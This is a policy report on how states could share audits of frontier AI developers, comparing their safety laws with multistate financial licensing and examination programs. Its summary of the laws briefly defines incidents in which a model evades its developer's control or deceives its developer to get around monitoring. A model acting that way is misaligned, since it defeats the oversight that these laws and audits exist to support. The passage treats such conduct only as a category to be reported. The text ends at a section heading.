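# Coordinating State Audits of Frontier AI Developers

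## What the states require and where repeated audits could arise

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding agents. Congress has passed no safety law written for these companies, so states have begun to write their own. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York enacted one that December and rewrote it in March 2026, and Illinois enacted one in July 2026. All three states require the largest developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028.

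If other states copy that last duty, a developer could face several audits a year of much the same conduct. Similar overlap exists in other fields. Money transmitters and mortgage lenders that operate nationwide answer to dozens of state supervisors, and a nurse who takes a job in another state may need a second license. Over decades, states developed ways to share the work or accept each other's results. One of those arrangements might let a single rigorous audit of an AI developer serve many states, but that depends first on what the AI laws require and how closely they match.

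An *audit* is a check by an independent private party that the developer hires and pays. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares it to an accounting firm's review of a listed company's books. An *examination* is a check by government employees with legal powers of access, such as a health inspector's visit to a restaurant kitchen. Illinois has created an audit, but none of the three laws sets up examinations.

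### Who is covered, and what they owe

All three states use the same tests for coverage. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as bill SB 315, use the same two thresholds.

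A developer below the revenue threshold must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents promptly, and be honest about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a framework or an audit. The main penalty clauses in all three laws name only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a smaller one would face for a late incident report.

The laws also target the same kind of catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion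 or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risk from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count.

A large developer's main duty is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Each law lists the same ten topics for the framework to cover. They include the capability thresholds at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and its handling of models that it runs only in-house. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but it violates the law if it fails to comply with its framework.

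The other duties follow from the framework. With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer publishes a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. It sends the state a summary of any assessment of risk from in-house use, normally every three months. And it reports critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. (Deception that an evaluation sets out to provoke does not count.)

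| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | Ten topics, yearly review | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same topics as California |
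| Transparency report | At or before release | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Responsible agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
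| Ownership filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois's act has a gap in its first year. It sets no date later than January 1, 2027, for transparency reports, which must summarize assessments made under a developer's framework, but it does not require a framework until 2028. The gap probably matters little in practice, because any large developer that California covers should have had a framework since the start of 2026.

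### What the Illinois auditor must check and report

Section 10(d) of the Illinois act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning only Section 10. That section covers the framework, the yearly review, the transparency reports, the summaries of in-house risk, the ban on materially misleading statements and the rules on redaction. A compulsory audit need not cover incident reporting (Section 15), the ownership filing (Section 18) or whistleblower protection (Section 20). There is some overlap with incident reporting, because one of the ten framework topics is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor should therefore check whether that procedure exists and whether staff follow it, but need not check whether a given report reached the state within 72 hours unless the framework commits the developer to that deadline.

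A large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

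The Illinois General Assembly also prescribed the contents of the report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and rationale for each, and any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated senior people to carry out the requirements and given them the power to do so;
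- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
- the method of the audit and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Nothing on this list requires the auditor to test a model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the evaluations its framework describes and reported the results honestly, without assessing whether the evaluations were any good. This is a serious limit for a state that wants to know whether a model is dangerous. But it also makes the audit easier for states to share, because the auditor largely checks the developer against its own framework, and a developer has little reason to write a different framework for each state.

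Audit method is a harder problem. The auditor must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have a settled body of such standards. For AI, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on several of these bills, names only one generally recognized risk management framework, a voluntary one that the federal standards institute NIST published in 2023. Two competent auditors could therefore audit the same developer in 2028, do quite different work, and both meet Illinois's requirement. A second state would have some reason to hesitate before relying on either report.

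A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. An unfavorable report carries no penalty, but it alerts the Attorney General to conduct that may itself be a violation, such as breaking a commitment in the framework.

### California and Virginia prepare for auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. The requirements apply to auditors, and no developer has to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements", which could be misread as requiring developers to be audited.

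The first law, SB 813, deals with independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that a government has designated as competent to assess AI risk. CalMatters' legislation database has the enacted text (*SB 813*, 2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that misrepresents its work, lets its cybersecurity lapse or loses its independence. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law expressly does not require AI developers, deployers or operators to engage an IVO.

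Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to hire an IVO even without a requirement. In one version, certification by a designated body was a defense to liability if a model later injured someone. In a later version, certification created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law offers much less, since an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not settle it. Demand for California's IVOs may therefore have to come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is the Illinois mandate, which takes effect on the day California's criteria are due.

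The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system "that are necessary for compliance with state law". A voluntary check of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would be covered. An audit for Illinois alone probably would not, because the registration form requires a list of the *California* laws under which the auditor works. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, and the agency can make regulations.

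AB 1405 also prescribes what a registered auditor must report, and its list differs from the Illinois one. California requires the scope and objectives of the audit, the documentation supporting its results, remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, and a description of the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access. Illinois does not require a description of limitations, but it does require the names of the audit team and conflicts of interest, which California's list omits. An auditor could satisfy both states with one longer report if someone planned for it before the audit began.

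Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its legislature passed identical bills, HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) and SB 384 (Virginia General Assembly, *Chapter 426*), directing the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative study body, to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs. The commission must consider, among other things, how other states assess AI models and what a framework would cost. The bill tracker PolicyRisk lists the commission's report as due November 1, 2026, and the Transparency Coalition expects the legislature to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

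The IVOs in Virginia's study would assess whether AI models or applications follow best practices "for the prevention of personal injury and property damage". That would include preventing injury to one person from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, a harm far below the threshold of 50 casualties in the three frontier laws. If Virginia made this assessment mandatory, an Illinois audit report would cover only part of it.

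### How much one audit could cover

An auditor who has finished the Illinois work will already have documented most of what California and New York require. The three laws share definitions of frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk. They also share the ten framework topics, the yearly review, the 30 days for publishing a changed framework with a justification, and the ban on materially misleading statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a de facto national standard. The similarity comes partly from New York's 2026 rewrite, which replaced most of its original law and, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely tracks California's.

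The states' requirements do not match exactly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the California and New York frameworks as identical. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A paragraph with little detail on the security of model weights, for example, might satisfy California but not New York. An auditor working for all three states would do best to test every framework against New York's wording, since a document that meets it should satisfy the other two.

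Incident reporting rules differ more visibly. If a developer learns at 9 a.m. on March 1 of facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, New York and Illinois require a report by 9 a.m. on March 4. California allows until March 16, assuming that discovery also dates from March 1. The developer can meet all three deadlines by filing everywhere by the earliest one. An auditor has slightly more work because the deadlines run from different events. New York's can run from a formal determination, Illinois's runs from a reasonable belief, and California's runs from discovery. This difference would complicate a broader audit that several states agreed to share, but not the audit that Illinois requires, because incident reports fall outside Section 10.

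The laws could also diverge. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and large frontier developer. New York's new office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. If California raised its computing threshold and Illinois kept the old one, an audit that covered every relevant model in Illinois might cover more than California required, which would be inconvenient. If California lowered its threshold, any shared audit would have a gap.

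### Where a second audit could come from

Only Illinois requires AI developers to undergo an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. The Transparency Coalition's October 2026 overview of new state audit measures lists Illinois, California and Virginia, but only the Illinois measure imposes a duty on developers. Repeated audits are therefore a forecast, and no AI developer has yet undergone a compulsory audit.

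The forecast rests mostly on how these laws spread. Legislators in New York and Illinois took California's text and added to it, so a legislature that starts from the Illinois version will already have an audit clause. California is also building the institutions that a mandate would need. However, New York's and California's legislators worked from nearly the same template and left audits out, and California's SB 813 expressly disclaims any duty. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but that opposition may deter other governors.

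A second state mandate would not necessarily require a second audit. If Colorado, for example, enacted Section 10(d) word for word, a developer could hire one firm, open its files once and have the firm sign a report for each state. The Illinois act does not prohibit this, but it also does not require Illinois to accept a report prepared for another state's law. All three existing laws make their duties cumulative with duties under other laws, so complying in one state does not excuse a developer from complying in another. The main problem would be small differences between state laws. One state might require auditors from its own registry, another might require the report by June, and a third might add whistleblower procedures to the scope. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but together they could lead several audit teams to review the same documents.

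### Terms from the older arrangements

States that faced this in other industries developed a vocabulary for it. Most of it makes sense from the driver's seat of a car.

A *license* is permission, such as a driver's license, that a person or company must have before doing something and that the state can refuse or take away. New York and Illinois come close to licensing, since a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current ownership filing. But neither law has the agency judge whether the developer is fit, so filing is more like registering a car than passing a driving test. This difference matters when borrowing methods from finance or nursing, where supervisors can back up everything else they do with the power to refuse or revoke a license.

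*Acceptance* is one state's decision to treat another state's examination or audit as satisfying its own requirement. A driver who moves from Ohio to Texas can usually swap licenses without a new road test, because Texas accepts Ohio's test.

A *lead state* runs a joint examination on behalf of the others, which agree to rely on its findings.

A *model law* is a text that experts draft for states to enact separately. Each legislature can adopt, change or reject it. The best-known example is the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs ordinary sales of goods in nearly every state. SB 53 has served as an informal model law for New York and Illinois, although its drafters wrote it for California alone.

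An *interstate compact* is a more binding agreement that each member state enacts as law, often with a joint commission to run it. Under the Driver License Compact, for example, a member state that convicts a visiting driver of speeding reports the conviction to the driver's home state.

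## Common rules, records and examination procedures

A state can safely rely on another state's examination only if both states require roughly the same things of a company, keep comparable records and check them in similar ways. State financial regulators have been developing common rules and procedures since 2008, mostly through the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the professional organization of financial regulators from all 50 states. They now have a model law for money transmitters, an agreement to share part of the licensing work, a national licensing database, an online system for running examinations, and an examination manual for mortgage companies. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, take part in some of these but not others.

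### A model law for money transmitters

Money transmitters, such as remittance services and payment apps, move money for their customers. Nearly every state requires them to be licensed, and for a long time each legislature wrote its own conditions. In August 2021 the CSBS board approved the Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA), which state regulators had drafted with industry experts. Under the MTMA a licensee must keep a minimum net worth, post a surety bond (a third party's promise to pay if the company cannot), and hold enough approved assets to cover what it owes its customers. Legislatures enact the text, and each state's supervisors apply it to the company's accounts. If Iowa and Tennessee calculate a company's required net worth the same way, one calculation can serve both.

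The text can also cover shared supervision. When West Virginia enacted much of the model law in 2022, it included provisions on multistate examinations and on accepting other states' examination reports, according to CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026).

States have adopted the model law steadily. According to CSBS's *Enabling State Coordination*, 14 states had enacted the whole text and five more had enacted key provisions by the end of 2023. The total reached 27 at the end of 2025, and CSBS (2026) put it at 31 on November 17, 2026, counting full and partial enactments together. CSBS adds that transmitters licensed in at least one adopting state handle 99% of reported money transmission. However, a company with 45 licenses counts in full toward that figure once one of its states adopts the model law, and it may still face different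 rules in the other 44.

The enacted texts differ in ways that affect particular companies. Minnesota and Nevada exempt payroll processors, which take an employer's money and pay its staff, while Iowa gives them only a limited exemption. Michigan legislators introduced two rival bills in 2026, one covering payroll processors and one exempting them. Minnesota and North Dakota enacted the optional chapter on virtual currency. Mississippi, Colorado and Virginia left it out of their 2025 laws, as the National Law Review noted. Illinois put the full model law into effect in January 2026. California enacted selected provisions, including those on net worth and on the people who control a company. New York is not on CSBS's August 2026 list of enactments.

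The law firm Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024) concluded that adopting a model law had not made state rules uniform. CSBS now concedes much the same, and adds that examiners interpret the same words differently, a problem legislatures cannot fix by copying the text more faithfully. Suppose a transmitter must show $2 million of tangible net worth and holds $1.5 million of it in bitcoin. It will pass only in states whose examiners count bitcoin as tangible. CSBS and an association of money transmitter regulators addressed this calculation in their first joint guidance, issued in June 2025, and had added documents on stablecoins and leases by April 2026. Companies and regulators can submit further questions through an online form, though CSBS warns that it will not answer all of them with official guidance.

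### Sharing the first review of a license application

A company that wants to send money in 30 states needs 30 licenses, and much of each application is the same. Under the Multistate MSB Licensing Agreement (MSB stands for money services business), one state reviews the common part for everybody. State Regulatory Registry's *Multistate MSB Licensing Agreement Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) sets out the steps:

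1. The company sends an intake form to Washington State's Department of Financial Institutions, which coordinates the program.
2. The participating states assign the company to one reviewing state, taking its headquarters and its preference into account.
3. That state carries out Phase One, the review of common requirements. These are the business plan, the owners and their backgrounds, the company's finances, and its compliance with federal anti-money-laundering law.
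4. If the application passes, the reviewing state certifies this to the others. The certification lasts 90 days.
5. The company applies to the other states, and each carries out Phase Two, a review of its own specific requirements, before it grants or refuses a license.

Under the agreement, a certification is not a license, and a state may refuse an applicant over an item that the reviewing state has already approved. Some work is also duplicated, since even a company that does everything correctly pays for two criminal background checks on each of its key people, one in each phase. As of January 2024, only 12 states could conduct Phase One, because only they had statutory authority to run criminal and credit checks on all of an applicant's owners. Another 20, including California and Illinois, took part in Phase Two only. New York was not a member, and it is not among the 31 members named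 in CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*.

Seven states began the agreement in February 2018. By 2021 there were 29, and CSBS reported that the agreement had cut licensing time for new companies by 25%. Ten more states had promised to join by the end of 2023, but membership reached only 33 that year and has since fallen to 31. The reported time saving also fell, to 9% in 2023. CSBS explains neither percentage, and the mix of applicants may have changed between them, so the 25% should not serve as a forecast for other industries. A saving of about a tenth would still be useful, but it is modest for a program with more than 30 members.

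The program's managers advise that a company seeking fewer than five licenses may gain little from it. Only one state requires an AI audit. Coordinating audits would probably be worthwhile with fewer than five states, however, because auditing a frontier developer every year is much more work than reviewing a license application.

### One database of licenses

The Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS) is the most widely used of the five. It opened in January 2008 with seven states. CSBS owns it through a nonprofit subsidiary, the State Regulatory Registry, whose board consists of state regulators. Companies and individuals use it to apply for licenses, renew them and report changes. They file ownership details, financial statements and surety bonds, and the system also holds test results, course credits and regulatory penalties. Sixty-seven state and territorial regulators use these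 records and decide every license application themselves. The public can look up a company's or a loan officer's license and disciplinary history on a free website.

In 2025, CSBS counted more than 34,700 companies with a state license in NMLS and more than 550,000 licensed or registered individuals. All 50 states use the system for mortgage licensing, largely because a 2008 federal law, the SAFE Act, requires every mortgage loan originator (a person who arranges home loans) to register or obtain a license through it. States adopted it voluntarily, and more slowly, for other industries. At the end of 2019, 46 agencies, including those of California, New York and Illinois, managed their money transmitter licenses in NMLS, according to State Regulatory Registry's *Building a Foundation for the Future*.

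New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's frontier AI office, already keeps records in a shared system, NMLS, although the state has adopted neither the model law nor the licensing agreement. New York would therefore probably accept a common database of ownership filings and audit reports more readily than a commitment to rely on another state's review. The database would have to be funded differently, because NMLS spreads its expenses over hundreds of thousands of fee-paying licensees, whereas only a small number of AI companies would qualify as large frontier developers.

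### What happens when the shared record is wrong

Mortgage licensing also shows the risk in relying on one record. Under the SAFE Act, a state-licensed loan originator must take at least 20 hours of courses before getting a license and eight hours every year afterward. NMLS must approve each course, and in 2019 it supervised 99 providers offering 1,555 approved courses. It also runs a single written test with a passing score of 75, which replaced a national test and 50 state tests. In 2025, only 52% of first attempts succeeded, according to *Report on the 2025 Operations of the State Regulatory Registry LLC* (2026), from Virginia's Bureau of Financial Institutions. Nurses also take one licensing test that every state uses.

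The yearly courses have no such test, so a state depends on the course record, which is sometimes false. In January 2026, National Mortgage Professional's *Conference of State Bank Supervisors* page reported that state regulators had sanctioned a loan originator for misrepresenting the completion of required education. At the end of 2019 the average originator held about 3.4 state licenses, so a single false credit would typically mislead three or four regulators. A course provider that sold false credits to many customers would mislead far more, and comparing records across states would not reveal the fraud because the records would all agree.

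A *shared blind spot* is a defect that every state misses because all of them rely on the same examiner, test or record. A common system also makes it easier to respond to a fraud, because once one state discovers it, the others learn which licenses it affects and can act together. With fifty separate systems, fewer states would be fooled at once, but each would find it harder to warn the rest. An AI audit that several states accepted would involve the same tradeoff. If the auditor accepted a developer's incomplete log of safety tests without checking it, every state relying on the audit would be misled.

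### An online system for running examinations

NMLS records who holds a license. State agencies use its companion, the State Examination System (SES), to schedule examinations together, draw on a library of examination programs, exchange messages with the company being examined and record their findings. An agency in another state can then read the examination and accept it, or use part of it, instead of starting again. SES can also track consumer complaints.

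Nine agencies tried SES in a pilot from October 2019 and completed seven examinations, with a national launch planned for 2020. State regulators have since carried out nearly 9,000 supervisory activities in it, a broader category than full examinations. Use remains uneven. In a 2025 speech, a CSBS representative said that the organization was improving SES so that more states would adopt it. Until 2025, the system lacked two fairly basic features, a workflow designed for money services businesses and two-way messaging between agencies and companies. CSBS's annual report counts activities rather than member states, so the participation of California, New York and Illinois is unclear.

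### The mortgage examination manual

In December 2008, after the mortgage market collapsed, states formed the Multistate Mortgage Committee to coordinate examinations of the largest lenders. All 50 states had adopted the committee's nationwide protocol by August 2009, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CSBS and AARMR issue mortgage industry supervision report* (2009), so the arrangement includes California, New York and Illinois.

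The committee's manual has procedures for examining a lender's compliance management, finances, anti-money-laundering program, lending, and servicing (collecting payments on existing loans), with supplements on individual federal statutes such as the Truth in Lending Act. The most practical part may be the standard paperwork on CSBS's *Mortgage Exam Manual and Supplements* page, which includes an information request to send to the lender, an examination plan, and templates for recording findings and writing the final report. When an examiner from Ohio uses these forms, a colleague in Oregon can easily follow the resulting report. The finished report is confidential, whereas Illinois will require AI developers to publish at least a high-level summary of each audit.

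States may use as much of the Multistate Mortgage Committee's *MMC Mortgage Examination Manual* (2017) as they like. Its cover letter describes it as a guide that does not hold examiners to "one precise course of action". The committee recommended that CSBS not make individual states' use of the manual a condition of accreditation, the review by which CSBS judges state agencies every five years. The committee selects or approves the examiner for joint examinations, so it has more control over quality than the manual's optional status suggests.

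One of its procedures, the "limited scope electronic" examination, takes standardization much further. Examiners run a lender's entire loan portfolio through software from a single vendor, ComplianceEase. The software can find an error that appears in one loan in a thousand, which examiners reading a sample of files could miss. But if the vendor has coded a rule wrongly, every participating state will miss violations of it unless someone checks by other means. The committee's procedures present the software as one limited form of examination, which seems appropriate.

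| | What states share | Take-up | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model law (MTMA) | Financial requirements for money transmitters | 31 states, in full or in part (2026) | In part | No | In full |
| Licensing agreement | First review of an application | 31 states (2025) | Phase Two only | No | Phase Two only |
| NMLS | License records, tests, course credits | 67 regulators; all 50 states for mortgages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
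| State Examination System | Examination files and schedules | Nearly 9,000 supervisory activities | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mortgage protocol and manual | Examination procedures and templates | All 50 states (protocol); manual optional | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What standard could an AI auditor follow?

In a frontier AI audit, the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois tells auditors to follow could mean either *audit rules* or *safety rules*. Audit rules would govern how an auditor gathers and weighs evidence, including how many records to sample, whom to interview, and how large a lapse must be to appear in the report. Safety rules would set how good a developer's tests and safeguards must be.

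Illinois mostly needs audit rules, because its auditor compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework. Even that comparison requires a good deal of judgment. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test for biological weapons risk before each release, then run the tests on a version of the model two weeks older than the one it released. One auditor might call this a material deviation while another might find substantial compliance and not report it, and the act has no rule for deciding between them.

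The candidate for common rules that developers know best is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on July 10, 2025, which is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed it by September 2025, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the memo *AI Audits* (2025), a developer that follows the code writes a report on its model and includes any available results from independent evaluators and independent security reviewers, or explains why there are none. The code sets expectations for the evaluators' qualifications, their access to the model, and their freedom from interference by the developer. These rules are useful for testing a model but help much less with the Illinois question of whether a company kept its promises over a year.

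*AI Audits* proposes to combine the two. A developer would keep one file for each family of models, in the EU format, and attach whatever else each state required. The memo shows how this would work under a Michigan bill and an earlier Illinois bill, both of which would have required yearly audits. The design closely resembles the licensing agreement, with a common part that one reviewer handles and a supplement for each state. It would save work, but it would standardize only the documents an auditor receives, not how the auditor judges them.

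NIST's risk management framework is broader still, describing how any organization can identify, measure and manage the risks of any AI system. It emphasizes continuous, independent measurement. An auditor could use it as a checklist for a developer's internal controls, which the Illinois report must assess in detail. But the framework does not define a material failure, so two auditors using it could still disagree about the two-week-old model.

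Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 comes closer to safety rules. The California Assembly's privacy committee quotes it at length in a July 2026 analysis of SB 813. Under the proposal, an independent evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review saying whether the risk report is adequate and rigorous, and whether the evaluator disagrees with the developer's estimate of the risk. Illinois does not require that last judgment, which is arguably the one the public would most want. Anthropic would itself undergo such reviews. It also calls on government to develop and publish standards for evaluators, an admission that adequate ones do not yet exist.

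The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have created two levels of standard. Under a *minimum compliance standard*, an auditor would check whether a system met California law. Under an *advanced safety standard*, an IVO would check whether the system went substantially beyond the law and followed the best emerging practice. Levels like these would help a second state decide whether to accept an audit report, because a report at the minimum level could not be mistaken for a finding that a model was safe. Unless California finishes its criteria for IVOs before the 2028 deadline, auditors will have to plan the first Illinois audits without them.

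### The objection that audits are premature

Industry groups argue that states should not require audits while such standards are missing. In a letter against AB 1405, California's registry of auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade association TechNet and two other groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive audit procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to be not only independent but also certified, accountable for misconduct and held to standards that courts and shareholders could rely on.

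TechNet made a similar argument in Illinois. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee on May 20, 2026, that the bill would have private parties make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, Capitol News Illinois reported. A week earlier, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Sponsors then amended the bill to clarify who may audit and what the audit must include, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. These changes did not satisfy TechNet, since Linero spoke after they were made. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups, objected that the audit clause broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year.

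California's record gives the objection some support. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators deleted the requirement in September 2025. The Assembly committee lists other California bills that also lost audit clauses. Based on its reading of the trade groups' letter, the committee's explanation is that legislators were interested in audits but had no framework for deciding who may conduct them, to what standard, and how to hold auditors accountable. The committee's answer was to build that framework. The Chamber then objected that SB 813's proposed seven-member commission could not have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. The committee suggested working groups as a remedy, and the enacted law requires them.

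The other reply is that standards come out of practice. Anthropic argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which standards would be effective, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime. The mortgage supervisors' history gives this some support, since they first formed a committee to coordinate examinations, and the committee then wrote the manual. But their examiners were checking loans against detailed statutes, and their manual drew on existing manuals from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and other federal agencies. AI auditors have no comparable manuals to borrow from, so their first attempts will probably vary more.

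Illinois can tolerate some of that variation because its Attorney General can question the developer about anything unclear in a report. A second state that accepted the report would be in a weaker position, relying on a phrase such as "substantially complied" without having chosen the auditor's method. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against sharing audits in 2028 than against conducting them. Waiting for complete standards would not remove the problem, as the disputes over tangible net worth show.

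Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, has the opposite worry, that today's modest requirements could become the long-term norm. A model law would increase that risk, because each state that enacted a weak standard would have to vote again to strengthen it. Procedures are easier to change, and the mortgage committee's information request, findings template and report format did not need approval from 50 legislatures. California, New York and Illinois could draft AI versions before the first audit begins. A findings template that required auditors to list every deviation, including those they judged immaterial, would let a second state see the two-week-old model and decide for itself.

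## One examination led by one state

Common forms and a shared filing system make each examination easier but do not reduce the number of examinations. Under One Company, One Exam, a program CSBS launched for money transmitters in 2021, a single team of examiners under a lead state examines a company on behalf of every state that licenses it. The program is probably the closest working model for an AI audit shared by several states.

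Before the program, states duplicated a great deal of work. CSBS's *Reengineering Nonbank Supervision* (2019) counted 71 transmitters operating in 40 or more states in early 2019, up from 37 in 2015. In 2018, states conducted 292 examinations of 160 transmitters licensed in more than one state. So 132 examinations, or 45%, covered a company that a state had already examined that year.

Members of the Money Transmitter Regulators Association (MTRA) had already agreed to coordinate in 2009, when they signed the *Money Transmitter Regulators Cooperative Agreement*. Under the agreement, the states that license a company ask one of them to act as lead. The lead state examines the company, with help from the others if it wants, and sends them its findings, but any of them may still run its own examination. One Company, One Exam keeps most of this arrangement and adds a stronger expectation that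 the other states will not examine the company themselves.

### From choosing a company to closing the file

A ten-member taskforce of state regulators, the Multistate MSB Examination Taskforce, schedules the examinations. Under CSBS's *Nationwide Cooperative Agreement for MSB Supervision* (2012), CSBS and MTRA each appoint five members, all from different agencies, and a decision needs six votes. In the pilot, the taskforce chose the company and the examiner in charge, who runs the examination and whose state is the lead state. According to CSBS's late-2021 slide presentation *MSB One Company, One Exam*, the taskforce also holds a quarterly scheduling call for all states, and the examiner in charge invites the company's home state to join.

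In 2021 the average team had examiners from four states, and 43% of examinations involved five or more states. A CSBS certificate introduced in July 2024 gives some idea of the experience regulators expect of the person in charge. Candidates must have examined money services businesses for at least five years and run nine examinations, four of them for the lead state of a multistate team.

In CSBS's *Networked Supervision "Makes Us All Better"*, Nebraska examiner Jeff Peterson describes running an examination of a large national lender under the mortgage version of the program, with 27 people from 12 states. He assigned topics by each state's strengths; Nebraska usually takes the financial review, for example, while another state might take cybersecurity. He also paired newer examiners with experienced ones. An earlier examination had become unwieldy because it involved so many people, and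 one lesson was to limit teams to about ten states.

The team sets the scope before it requests documents. An examination of a money transmitter normally covers operations, finances, management and compliance with federal anti-money-laundering law, with more attention to whatever looks riskiest at that company. Other states need to speak up during planning, and the 2009 agreement calls for them to tell the lead state about local laws that it may want to cover. If Kansas had an unusual rule about refunds and nobody mentioned it at this stage, the team would not test for it, and the report Kansas received would not cover it.

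During the examination, the company deals with one contact instead of answering the same request from several states. The examiners give their findings and working papers (the evidence behind the findings) to the examiner in charge. Peterson says the process can take six to eight months, from planning to the company's formal response. A yearly AI audit on that schedule would take half of each year or more, and a developer might release several models before the auditor finished.

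The lead state then prepares the report and sends it to the company. CSBS's 2022 standards for accrediting agencies that supervise money services businesses allow lead states an average of 60 days to do this after the closing meeting with management. CSBS explained in a 2012 letter that when state and federal agencies examine a bank jointly, the lead agency manages the process but the agencies settle the findings together. If they cannot agree, each can issue its own report. A shared AI audit would need a similar option, because the Illinois act requires only the lead auditor's signature, which could conceal a dispute within the team.

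Finally, team leaders from the participating states confirm in the State Examination System that the examination has closed, a step that CSBS added in an update. The company may still face enforcement after that. The lead state tries to coordinate any enforcement, but under the 2009 agreement each state may take its own action after giving reasonable notice.

### Three ways to use the report

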